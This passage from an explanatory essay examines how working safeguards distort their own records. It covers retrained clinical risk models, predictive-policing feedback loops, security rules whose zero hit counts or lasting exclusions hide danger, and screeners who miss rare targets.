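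Some deployed models may change outcomes much more. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary results from a trial, randomized by groups of patients, in which an early warning system reduced deaths by 35.6%. If that result holds, a hospital that retrained a mortality model on the new records would have about two deaths to learn from for every three that would have occurred without the system.

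To estimate the damage from retraining, a hospital needs to know how often its model's warnings prevent the predicted event. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, designed a study to measure this for CHARTwatch, a system that warns hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate. Colacci plans to survey clinicians and review patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then retrain models using prevention rates informed by the results. Clinicians will have to judge what would have happened to each patient without the alert, so the measured rate will depend partly on their opinions.

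### Updating a score without losing the danger

Scotland's SPARRA system estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year for almost everyone in the country, and family doctors can use the scores to decide who needs extra care. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built a fourth version using records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see scores from the third. If doctors had helped patients with some risk factor avoid admission, that factor would look less dangerous in the new data, and the fourth version could direct care away from those patients.

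The researchers suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores. This slightly reduces accuracy, but it prevents the new version from lowering anyone's score just because the old one worked. It also means a patient whose risk has really fallen, perhaps because of a better drug, may keep a high score.

The third version's success may also have affected its comparison with the fourth. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked as most at risk, about 4,000 more on the fourth version's list than on the third's went on to have an emergency admission or die. Most of that gain may reflect better prediction. But if doctors had prevented some admissions among people with high scores on the third version, those people would count as its errors.

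Simple corrections to the training data can fail. If a hospital leaves out everyone who received treatment, the remaining patients are mostly those the model scored as low-risk. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) point out the same problem in checking a model's accuracy. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, neither leaving out treated patients nor adding a marker for them fully restored the retrained model's specificity. A marker for treatment can also make predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a model may associate treatment with danger and raise the predicted risk of patients whom treatment has made safer.

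*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) instead includes the model's deployment in the analysis and tries to recover the risk patients would face without the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, apply similar reasoning to a model's accuracy figures. Suppose a hospital's model raises an alert for 200 of its 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 80 of those 200 would deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 800. If doctors prevent 40 of the 80 cases, only 20% of alerts appear correct in the record, when the true figure is 40%. The model also appears to have caught 40 of 60 cases (67%), when it caught 80 of 100.

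If the hospital can estimate that treatment prevented 40 cases, it can add them back. Let *A* be an alert, *D* a recorded deterioration, and *CE* the change that the model caused in the overall rate of deterioration, which is −0.04 in this example. The share of alerts that would have been correct without the extra treatment is

$$P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE}{P(A)} = 0.20+\frac{0.04}{0.20}=0.40$$

Ansari and colleagues estimate *CE* from how many more patients receive treatment after the model comes into use and how much the treatment helps them. In their simulations, when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected figures were off by about 40% for the share of cases caught and 65% for the share of alerts that were correct. The corrected figures closely matched the true ones.

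The correction assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, so it would fail if doctors also became less watchful of patients without an alert. It also requires an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works. Ordinary hospital records may not provide one, because doctors choose whom to treat partly for reasons they don't write down. A randomized trial of the treatment avoids that problem, and the hospital can use its result without withholding the model's alerts from anyone.

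## Predictive policing and the difference between finding crime and preventing it

When doctors prevent an emergency, their records understate the danger. The best-known studies of feedback in policing describe the opposite effect. Police patrolling an area find crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and the department treats the area's longer record as a reason to send more patrols. Patrols can therefore gain support whether or not they prevent any crime.

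Both loops are possible because recorded crime depends on how much crime people commit and on how much of it the police learn about. A patrol may scare offenders away, which reduces recorded crime, but it also puts officers where they can notice crimes, which increases it.

The studies are about predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to forecast where crime is most likely and the police department sends patrols there.

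### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what such software would do with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city without relying on police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

According to the estimates, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, varying mainly with population density. But the drug arrests police recorded in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

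Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of this software. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes, in which each quake makes aftershocks more likely. It divides a city into small squares and predicts the crime rate in square *n* at time *t* as

$$\lambda_n(t)=\mu_n+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here *μ*ₙ is the square's long-term rate, and each crime recorded at an earlier time *t*ᵢ raises the prediction. *θ* sets the size of that increase and *ω* sets how quickly it fades. The formula has no term for patrols, so it can't distinguish an increase in crime from an increase in officers looking for it.

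For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would have selected for extra patrols. It mostly selected places that the police records already overrepresented. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although the survey suggested that all these groups used drugs at similar rates.

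Up to this point, the algorithm had only copied an existing pattern. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later predictions. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and untargeted squares then widened. The simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but it can't show that they do, because the 20% increase was an assumption.

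### An urn and two neighborhoods

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed this loop mathematically using a much simpler model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One police officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same color to the urn.

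A neighborhood with 70% of the records therefore gets about 70% of the patrols. The goal in the model is for each neighborhood's share of patrols to equal its share of crime, so this policy would be reasonable if the records matched the crime. Officers in the model are also perfectly fair, meaning they find crime at its true rate in both neighborhoods.

Even if the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the officer's patrols don't settle at an even split. The long-run share that goes to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1. The curve's shape here depends only on how many balls of each color the urn started with. If it started with one of each, every split is equally likely, so the officer could easily end up spending 90% of the time in one neighborhood.

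A longer record reduces the influence of luck but preserves any imbalance already there. Ensign and colleagues ran experiments using two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents. If those areas had equal crime rates, the first would still end up with about 62% of the patrols, and very probably between 59% and 65%. Because the urn contains a record of crimes but not of visits, the officer never discovers that the rates are equal. Dividing the crimes found in each area by the days spent there would soon reveal that they are.

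Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If the urn holds *n*_A red balls and *n*_B black ones, the odds that the next new ball is black are

$$\frac{0.11\,n_B}{0.10\,n_A}=1.1\times\frac{n_B}{n_A}$$

B's odds of getting the next record are always 10% higher than its current odds of being drawn from the urn. B's share therefore tends to keep growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B, even though its correct share is about 52%.

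However, this shift can be very slow. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color, B's share would take roughly 37 years of daily patrols to rise from 50% to 60%, and billions of years to reach 90%, ignoring chance variation. With such similar rates, an unbalanced starting record would be a bigger problem for a real department than this slow drift.

The loop ran much faster in the simulations based on Oakland. The difference between the two areas was much larger, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. Within 1,000 simulated days, practically all patrols were going to the area with more crime, which should have received 57% of them.

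### Crimes that residents report

So far, the urn has contained only discovered incidents, meaning crimes that officers find on patrol. Police records also contain reported incidents, such as crimes that residents call 911 about. Residents of A can report crimes even if the officer is always in B, so red balls keep entering the urn and B can't take over completely.

Ensign and colleagues give the two kinds of incident weights that add up to 1. If *w* is the weight on residents' reports and *λ*_A and *λ*_B are the crime rates, A's long-run share of patrols, *x*, is the solution between 0 and 1 of

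$$\Delta x^2-(\Delta+R)x+w\lambda_A=0$$

where Δ = (1 − *w*)(*λ*_B − *λ*_A) and *R* = *w*(*λ*_A + *λ*_B). With crime rates of 10% and 11%, this gives:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (correct) |

As Ensign and colleagues emphasize, reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it. But once reports count for half, the remaining error in the Oakland example is small. The first area would get about 60% of patrols, when its correct share is 57%. The loop is therefore most dangerous for crimes that enter the record almost entirely through police activity, such as drug possession.

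The table assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both neighborhoods, which is unlikely. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites Levitt's research on 26 large American cities, in which a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. If patrols encourage people to report crime, those reports can also contribute to the feedback loop. Policing can also discourage reports. Isaac cites an estimate that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighborhoods made 22,200 fewer 911 calls after the city's police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

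Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require changing the software. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other color. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the officer discards 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If crime rates are equal, the officer finds nine times as many crimes in A as in B but records them at one-ninth the rate, so both neighborhoods add equally to the record. Residents' reports don't depend on where the officer goes, so all of them are recorded.

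On average, this has the same effect as giving each discovery less weight the more often police visit the area. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm this way, its simulated patrols varied noisily around the correct shares. The correction throws away a lot of data, 82% of all discoveries in the example just given. It also can't help with an area that police never visit, which would need another source of evidence, such as randomly assigned patrols.

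### Adding deterrence to the model

In the urn model, patrols have no effect on how much crime there is. The following illustration, with invented numbers, adds that effect. A neighborhood would have 10 crimes a week without patrols. Police are present for a share *s* of the time, and constant patrols would prevent 80% of the crime. If officers record only the crimes that happen while they are there,

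$$\text{true crime}=10(1-0.8s),\qquad \text{recorded crime}=10s(1-0.8s)$$

The last column of the table shows what the record would be if residents also reported half of the crimes that officers missed.

| Share of time patrolled | True crime | Recorded by officers alone | Recorded with residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
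| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Officers record two crimes a week whether they patrol a quarter of the time or constantly, but eight crimes occur each week in the first case and two in the second. More enforcement can therefore raise or lower the number of recorded crimes. In this example, recorded crime rises with patrol time until officers are present 62.5% of the time, then falls.

If a department increased patrols from 25% to 50% of the time, recorded crime would rise from 2 to 3, and the department might conclude that the neighborhood was getting worse even though true crime had fallen by a quarter. If a department ended constant patrols, recorded crime would drop from 2 to 0 while true crime rose from 2 to 10. The shop manager who switched off the card filter got chargebacks some weeks later, but this department would get no such warning unless residents reported crimes. With those reports, recorded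 crime would rise from 2 to 5.

If the department knew what share of the time officers patrolled the neighborhood, it could work out how many crimes occurred there. Two recorded crimes divided by a patrol share of 0.25 gives the true figure of 8, and two divided by a share of 1 gives 2. But without any patrols there would have been 10 crimes. To estimate that number, the department would also need to know how much crime its patrols deter.

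### Trials of patrols

Researchers have measured deterrence by randomly choosing which places get extra patrols. In a Philadelphia experiment, officers patrolled 60 high-crime areas on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those areas had 23% fewer crimes than 60 similar areas without the extra patrols, according to *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). The paper also cites a trial by Sherman and Weisburd that aimed for only three hours of patrol a day and still reduced crime and disorder. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review that reported notable reductions in 80% of police efforts focused on high-crime areas.

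Trials like these usually measure crime from police records or calls to the police. If the extra officers discovered crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the true reductions were larger than the measured ones.

Trials of predictive software have given weaker results. Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's method in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Every day, the algorithm and a human analyst each chose 20 small squares on a map, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map. On days with the algorithm's map, more patrol time was associated with less crime. At average patrol levels, this amounted to 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week, or 7.4%. The reduction with the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

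The trial assigned maps at random but not patrol time. Officers visited the squares when they were free, so they may have spent less time there on days with a lot of crime. Patrols would then seem to reduce crime even if they had no effect. In a later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol.

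In one division in the trial, the forecast may have looked worse because police acted on it. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers didn't receive its map and 3.9% on days when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected a decline like this, because patrols should suppress some of the predicted crime. But the figures come from only 46 and 38 crimes, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest including patrol times and locations in future models.

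In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. One group continued as usual. In the other three, officers learned the predicted crime areas at roll call, and two of these groups also dedicated a car to those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. Marked cars were associated with 31% less property crime than in the control districts, but the result was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. Estimated violent crime was higher with marked cars, but this was not statistically significant either. Crime counts were very low, with 68 property crimes over three months in the targeted areas of all five control districts combined. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a US Justice Department assessment, concludes that on balance the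 program did not have its intended effects on crime.

### Whether the simulations overstate the loop

Brantingham and colleagues object that studies such as Lum and Isaac's are hypothetical, and that most predictive policing software uses crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and car theft. Any feedback would then direct police toward places where victims are asking for help. PredPol told the news site Mic that it did not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*).

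Lum replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. Lum also points out that the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use being right. If patrols find extra crime and the software uses it, even an initially representative record will become unrepresentative. Isaac adds that in emails with San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the things the company could predict.

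There is good evidence that enforcement can produce large numbers of records for this kind of offense. Isaac describes how New York City police shifted their strategy toward minor offenses in the 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and where they occurred changed as the police changed where they looked. Public marijuana use is unlikely to have grown twenty-one-fold in those nine years.

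The arrest results from the Los Angeles trial are less clear. Brantingham and colleagues found about twice as many arrests in the squares chosen by the algorithm as in those chosen by analysts, but the algorithm's squares also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third, and the racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly. These results suggest that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, but they can't show that either was unbiased, since both used police records. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes could also hide the feedback loop, because a patrol that discovers an offense and arrests someone adds to both numbers.

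More realistic simulations still produce runaway effects, though not always. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) modeled three systems in Baltimore. In most scenarios, racial bias in patrols grew unless the pattern of crime changed enough to move the police to other neighborhoods. The three systems also responded differently to feedback.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the most direct evidence. It examined patrols in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, PredPol added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it used there, which changed the map squares it sent to officers. It kept calculating squares from the old list of crimes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places that officers had and had not been told to patrol. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went.

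Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30%, or about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares in each shift, with no sign that crime had moved to neighboring squares. Traffic incidents seem to have increased, though the evidence for this was weaker. Officers usually have to be present to record a traffic offense, whereas a burglary victim can call the police. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the software uses.

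Patrols did increase one of the software's inputs, calls about gunshots, by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. But serious crime fell by more than five times as much. Most of those crimes were also inputs, so successful patrols probably lowered a square's future score overall and made officers less likely to return. With this mix of crimes, the software was therefore more likely to erase the evidence for its patrols than to send officers back to the same squares indefinitely.

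## Security rules that have stopped firing

The software that applies a security rule on a computer network can log every match. A rule's hit count is the number of matches in a given period. Security teams use hit counts to look for rules they can remove, and a rule that has matched nothing for a year is an obvious candidate.

A firewall controls which traffic may enter or leave a network. Each of its rules applies an action, such as allowing or blocking, to certain traffic, such as anything sent from a particular address. An intrusion detection system compares traffic with patterns from known attacks and alerts an analyst when it finds a match. An intrusion prevention system also blocks the matching traffic.

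Teams remove these rules because checking traffic against thousands of them takes processing power, and because mistakes are hard to spot in a long list. Some organizations also have policies that require them to remove dormant rules after a set period, which is partly why Amazon Web Services added hit counts to its firewall in 2026. Other customers have to show auditors that particular controls work, which is difficult for a rule with no hits.

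A firewall rule's hit count is better evidence than the shop's chargebacks because it includes failed attempts. If attackers keep trying something the rule blocks, the count rises, much as the courthouse guard's log grows with every gun found at the door. But a count of zero means only that no matching traffic reached the rule. The attackers may have given up, changed their tools or not arrived yet, or something else may have stopped them first.

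### Permissions and blocks

Much of the advice about unused rules makes the most sense for rules that allow traffic. Palo Alto Networks' *Remove Unused Rules* gives the example of a company that no longer uses a file-transfer program called Tsunami but still has a firewall rule allowing its traffic. An attacker might be able to use that opening, and removing the rule closes it.

Removing a block can do the opposite, and mistakes with blocks are harder to notice:

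| Unused rule | What happens if removing it was a mistake | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Allows traffic | The firewall stops legitimate traffic | The people who needed it |
| Blocks traffic | An attack may get through | Perhaps nobody |
| Detects attacks | An attack no longer raises an alert | Perhaps nobody |

The effect of removing a block also depends on the rules below it. Many firewalls block anything that no rule allows, so a block on one of them matters only if a later rule would allow some of the same traffic. Suppose one rule blocks a group of addresses and the next lets everyone reach the company's website. Deleting the block would let those addresses reach the website too. A team can check for this kind of overlap by reading the rules, whatever the hit counts are.

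A checklist item from the security company Tenable recommends disabling unused firewall policies and doesn't distinguish permissions from blocks. Palo Alto Networks recommends disabling a rule for a while before deleting it, in case the business still needs it, and warns that some legitimate traffic appears only once a quarter or once a year. Waiting a full year is a sensible precaution for a permission, since most businesses repeat their activities within that time, but it is less informative for a block because attackers don't follow a yearly schedule.

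Suppose a company has 1,000 rules, each blocking a different attack that reaches the company at random about once every five years. In any 90 days, only about 48 of the rules would match anything. If the company removed every rule that went 90 days without a hit, it would delete the other 952, even though all the attacks are still in use. A security provider that monitored 100 such companies could pool their counts and expect about five hits per rule in the same 90 days. Fewer than 1% of the rules would have none. Pooling would help less with attacks designed for a single company.

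Hit counts can also mislead teams about rules that allow traffic. AWS's firewall counts a hit only when a match creates an alert log, and by default such rules don't create alert logs. A rule that thousands of people rely on every day can therefore have no recorded hits.

### When an earlier rule takes the traffic

Firewalls typically work down a list and apply the first rule that matches. A rule gets no hits if earlier rules match all its traffic, which engineers call shadowing. *Platform-Independent Firewall Policy Representation* (2008) gives an example with two rules that drop traffic. The first covers a range of 65,536 addresses and the second covers a single address within that range, so the second never fires. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) notes that several earlier rules can also combine to shadow a later one, which is harder to spot by eye.

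Deleting the single-address rule would change nothing at first, but it would matter if someone later narrowed the rule above it. Similarly, a low-priority fraud rule can start to affect decisions when someone switches off a higher one.

A rule with no hits can be a sign of danger if an earlier rule matches the same packets but takes the opposite action. *FAME*, which presents a tool for managing firewall conflicts, warns that harmful packets can then get into a private network. A blocking rule placed after a broad allow rule has no hits because the firewall is letting the attack in. Someone who deletes the blocking rule as unused also removes the best clue that the allow rule is too broad.

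Masking can also happen between separate firewalls. *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies* (2008) describes a firewall near the destination that blocks traffic an earlier firewall has already blocked. Suppose both firewalls block remote logins from the internet. The inner firewall's rule has no hits, so one team deletes it. A year later, another team replaces the outer firewall and leaves out its rule, believing the inner firewall still has one. Neither firewall now blocks remote logins, although either deletion alone would have been harmless.

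Software can find shadowed rules without waiting for traffic. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) classifies the conflicts that arise within and between firewalls. *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies* (2011) looks for them with methods programmers use to check code without running it. Such a check can show that a rule could never fire. If the rule could have fired but hasn't, the team needs evidence about the attack itself. A rule with no hits may be a sound defense against an attack that hasn't come yet, a possibility AWS omits when it tells customers that such a rule is "either stale or not ordered correctly".

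### One provider's 130,000 rules

Most detection rules seem to fire rarely. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. The company used about 130,000 intrusion detection rules, some written by its staff and the rest bought from two vendors. Its logs from mid-2009 to mid-2018 contain more than 62 million alerts, but about 85% of the rules never fired in that time.

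That percentage is hard to interpret because the company began keeping copies of the vendors' rules only in 2018, about when the alert logs end. The total includes rules that the vendors wrote too late to appear in the logs, and leaves out older ones that they had already deleted. The company's records of its own rules go back to 2008, and about 71% of those rules never fired. This figure may still be too high, since the rule records continue to 2021, after the alert logs end.

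Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, found that rules fired even more rarely at another security provider. Excluding rules meant only to give analysts background information, 791 of roughly 280,000 rules fired at two client organizations in 390 days. Detection rules usually get no hits, so a lack of hits doesn't by itself show that a particular rule is useless.

A high hit count doesn't show that a rule is useful either. At the company that Vermeer and colleagues studied, 672 rules produced 80% of the alerts, but only 89 of these rules led analysts to open an investigation. In a random sample of 50 of the 672, 28% had been quiet until a single event set them off, sometimes thousands of times in one day. A review shortly before that event could have listed them as unused. But the sample contained only rules with many alerts, so it can't show how often a quiet rule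 becomes active. Some of the bursts may also have been false alarms.

The company's own rules also led to the most incidents in their first few weeks. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that attackers may move on to newer methods and organizations may fix the weaknesses the attacks relied on. If organizations fix the weaknesses, a rule can stop firing partly because its early alerts were useful.

### Noisy rules get the attention

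A rule can become less effective because nobody updates it, even if nobody deletes it. In the provider's combined collection, rules that had fired were over eight times as likely to be updated as rules that hadn't. But most updates to the vendors' rules replaced the addresses of known malicious servers or made other bulk changes. Rules that had fired were only 12.5% more likely than the others to have their detection logic changed.

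Even this comparison consists mostly of vendors' rules, and the vendors didn't base their changes on this company's alerts. The company's own rules are a better test because the people who edited them could get feedback from the analysts:

| What the rule had done | Number of rules | Changes to detection logic per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never fired | 2,506 | 0.25 |
| Raised alerts but led to no investigated incident | 447 | 0.97 |
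| Led only to genuine incidents | 276 | 0.45 |
| Led to at least one false alarm that analysts investigated | 293 | 1.38 |

Staff changed rules that had raised alerts almost four times as often as they changed silent ones, and made the most changes to rules that had led to a wasted investigation. Age may explain part of this difference, since older rules have had more chances both to fire and to need editing. Some silent rules may also need no changes. But one employee pointed out that an old rule may miss a new version of the malicious tool it was written to detect, in which case it stays silent during an attack.

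The company's own collection grew from 20 rules to 2,065 over the period. Staff deleted some rules, including 12% that they had never edited. The table covers 3,522 rules, so they may have removed many more, although that total might include some that never left testing. The vendor Emerging Threats occasionally deleted large batches, including many rules based on outdated server addresses and security certificates. The other vendor deleted few rules. One employee said, "we tend to only delete rules if they're actually, like, flooding."

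### Why few people worried about missed attacks

For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 people at nine organizations about how they manage such rules. Seven interviewees worked at one company, apparently the provider in the 2022 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false alarms, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern. One of them worked on incident response, and so would have to deal with the consequences of a missed attack. Another, a manager, considered missed attacks worse for security and false alarms worse for analysts' workload. The third had only six months' experience, and the researchers suggest that a beginner may understand the work less well. Someone new may also not have learned yet to worry mainly about workload.

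The others had practical reasons to focus on false alarms. Analysts have to process every alert, and too many can crash their systems. An intrusion prevention system can also cut off a client's legitimate traffic, which is partly why one government organization had recently switched from blocking traffic to raising alerts. A missed attack causes analysts no such trouble until someone discovers it. Vermeer and colleagues found that rule writers rarely received information about missed attacks and generally believed they were catching the threats they needed to catch.

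Staff at one company tested new rules on several large customers' networks. If a rule didn't fire, they assumed it was probably well written and put it into use. The test shows that a rule won't flood the analysts with alerts, but a rule with a typo that keeps it from matching anything would also pass.

Seven of the nine organizations aimed to cover the threats to each client's particular network, and five of those seven removed old rules that the network no longer required, for example because every copy of a vulnerable program had been updated. Knowing that the vulnerable program is gone is much better evidence that a rule is no longer needed than knowing that the rule has stopped firing. But someone has to check each rule by hand, which is easier with a small collection. The other organizations kept old rules if the threat was severe enough. Processing load was a serious concern for only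 two organizations, which monitored connections carrying up to 100 gigabits per second.

False alarms were a more common reason to switch rules off. Clients can't easily improve a vendor's rule that raises too many of them, because the vendor's next update will undo the change. Staff at one organization therefore disabled such rules and accepted the loss of protection.

### Exceptions that stay in place

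A maintainer can quiet a noisy rule without disabling it by adding an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced exclusions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87% of the exclusions were still in force after three years.

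One Sigma rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component used to manage backup copies of files. Ransomware often interferes with these copies before encrypting a computer, but ordinary backup software uses the component too. In October 2022, the maintainers excluded every program in the two standard Program Files folders. They added a comment asking users to replace the folders with the names of the programs they run, but the exclusion was still in the public rule three and a half years later. An attacker with enough access to put ransomware in one of those folders could load the component without triggering this rule.

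Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose that people usually review a rule because it has fired. An exclusion prevents the rule from firing in the excluded case, so nothing prompts anyone to reconsider it. At the shop, the manager weakened the filter because its success had hidden the danger. Here, people weaken the rule because it is noisy, and the exclusion then hides evidence that might have led them to restore it.

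The timing of withdrawals fits this explanation, since 76% happened within a year. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against some attack technique as on rules with alternatives, so the possible consequences don't seem to have affected which exclusions people revisited. But the study didn't measure why maintainers left exclusions alone, and many may have stayed because the excluded program was still harmless. Although the study observed no attacks, it found that 64% of the file locations and names used in exclusions would be easy for an attacker to imitate, because any program with the right filename qualifies and the attacker needs no special access.

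Rules change in other ways besides gaining exclusions. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, followed 6,859 rules from Sigma and a similar collection run by the software company Splunk. About 56% of the rules had their detection logic changed at least once. Long and Evans used a language model to classify the purpose of each change, and found that between a quarter and a third of those rules had alternated between catching more activity and reducing false alarms. In Sigma, 41% of the changes were meant to catch more and 30% to reduce false alarms. A rule can therefore gain new targets while it accumulates exclusions, so the growth in exclusions doesn't show that the collection as a whole catches fewer attacks.

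### Deletion or neglect

These studies offer little evidence that security teams often delete rules because the rules have succeeded. Long and Evans counted 283 deletions among 4,204 Sigma rules and 345 among 2,655 Splunk rules, over histories of up to nine years. Some of the deleted rules had been merged with others, and the maintainers of a public collection can't see most users' hit counts, so probably few rules were deleted because they had stopped firing.

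Security managers similarly told Basile and Lioy that firewall policies only grow, because nobody wants to risk removing a rule that a previous manager created. Old rules therefore stay in place, and nobody investigates why they were added. Basile and Lioy knew of no published statistics, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it agrees with what Vermeer and colleagues found at the provider. For most dormant rules, neglect seems to be a bigger risk than deletion. This could change as hit counts become easier to check, especially in organizations that require staff to remove dormant rules.

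Some old rules are worth keeping. Teuwen and colleagues examined 42 security incidents and found that 10 were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One rule from 2014 was designed to detect computers infected with Zeus, malware that generates many random-looking web addresses to find the server controlling it. The rule raised an alert after repeated failed attempts to look up such addresses, and it caught a different infection that used a similar technique.

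A team that deleted every rule older than two years would have missed those 10 incidents unless it found them some other way. But these old rules had not stopped firing, and some detected common activity such as network scans. The incidents also came from only two organizations. New rules were valuable too, since four other incidents in the same data came to light only through rules less than about a week old.

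None of these studies documents an attack that succeeded because someone had retired the rule against it. Such a case would be hard to recognize, because the attack would not have triggered the retired rule, and investigators would have to know that the rule had existed. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that teams can safely retire quiet rules.

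## How people judge violations once they become rare

People judge cases less consistently than a fixed firewall rule does. The decisions of airport screeners, radiologists and fraud analysts depend partly on prevalence, the share of inspected cases that are real violations. When a safeguard works, prevalence falls, and reviewers may then overlook serious violations or start counting cases they would once have let pass as violations. Either change distorts the record that people use to judge the safeguard.

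### Missing what is seldom there

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner imitated baggage screening by having volunteers search images of jumbled objects for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

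*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. Their threshold for reporting a target rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change.

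A simple model shows why a higher threshold can make sense. Suppose each image gives the viewer an impression of some strength. Impressions vary around 0 for images without a tool and around *d* for images with one, both with a standard deviation of 1. The viewer reports a tool if the impression is stronger than *k*. If *p* is the prevalence, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

$$k=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

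With *d* at 2.95, a viewer who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible would miss 7% of the tools when half the images contain one, just as the volunteers did. At 1% prevalence, the same viewer would miss 53%, which is more than the volunteers missed.

But the formula gives a missed tool and a false alarm equal weight. At an airport, missing a gun is far worse than searching a harmless bag. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence is the one that misses only 7% of tools. The low-prevalence effect is therefore most harmful where violations are rare and serious, and a good safeguard often creates that situation.

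A higher threshold may not explain every miss. People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared 60 people's searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious would help less than giving them shorter shifts.

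### Professional screeners and radiologists

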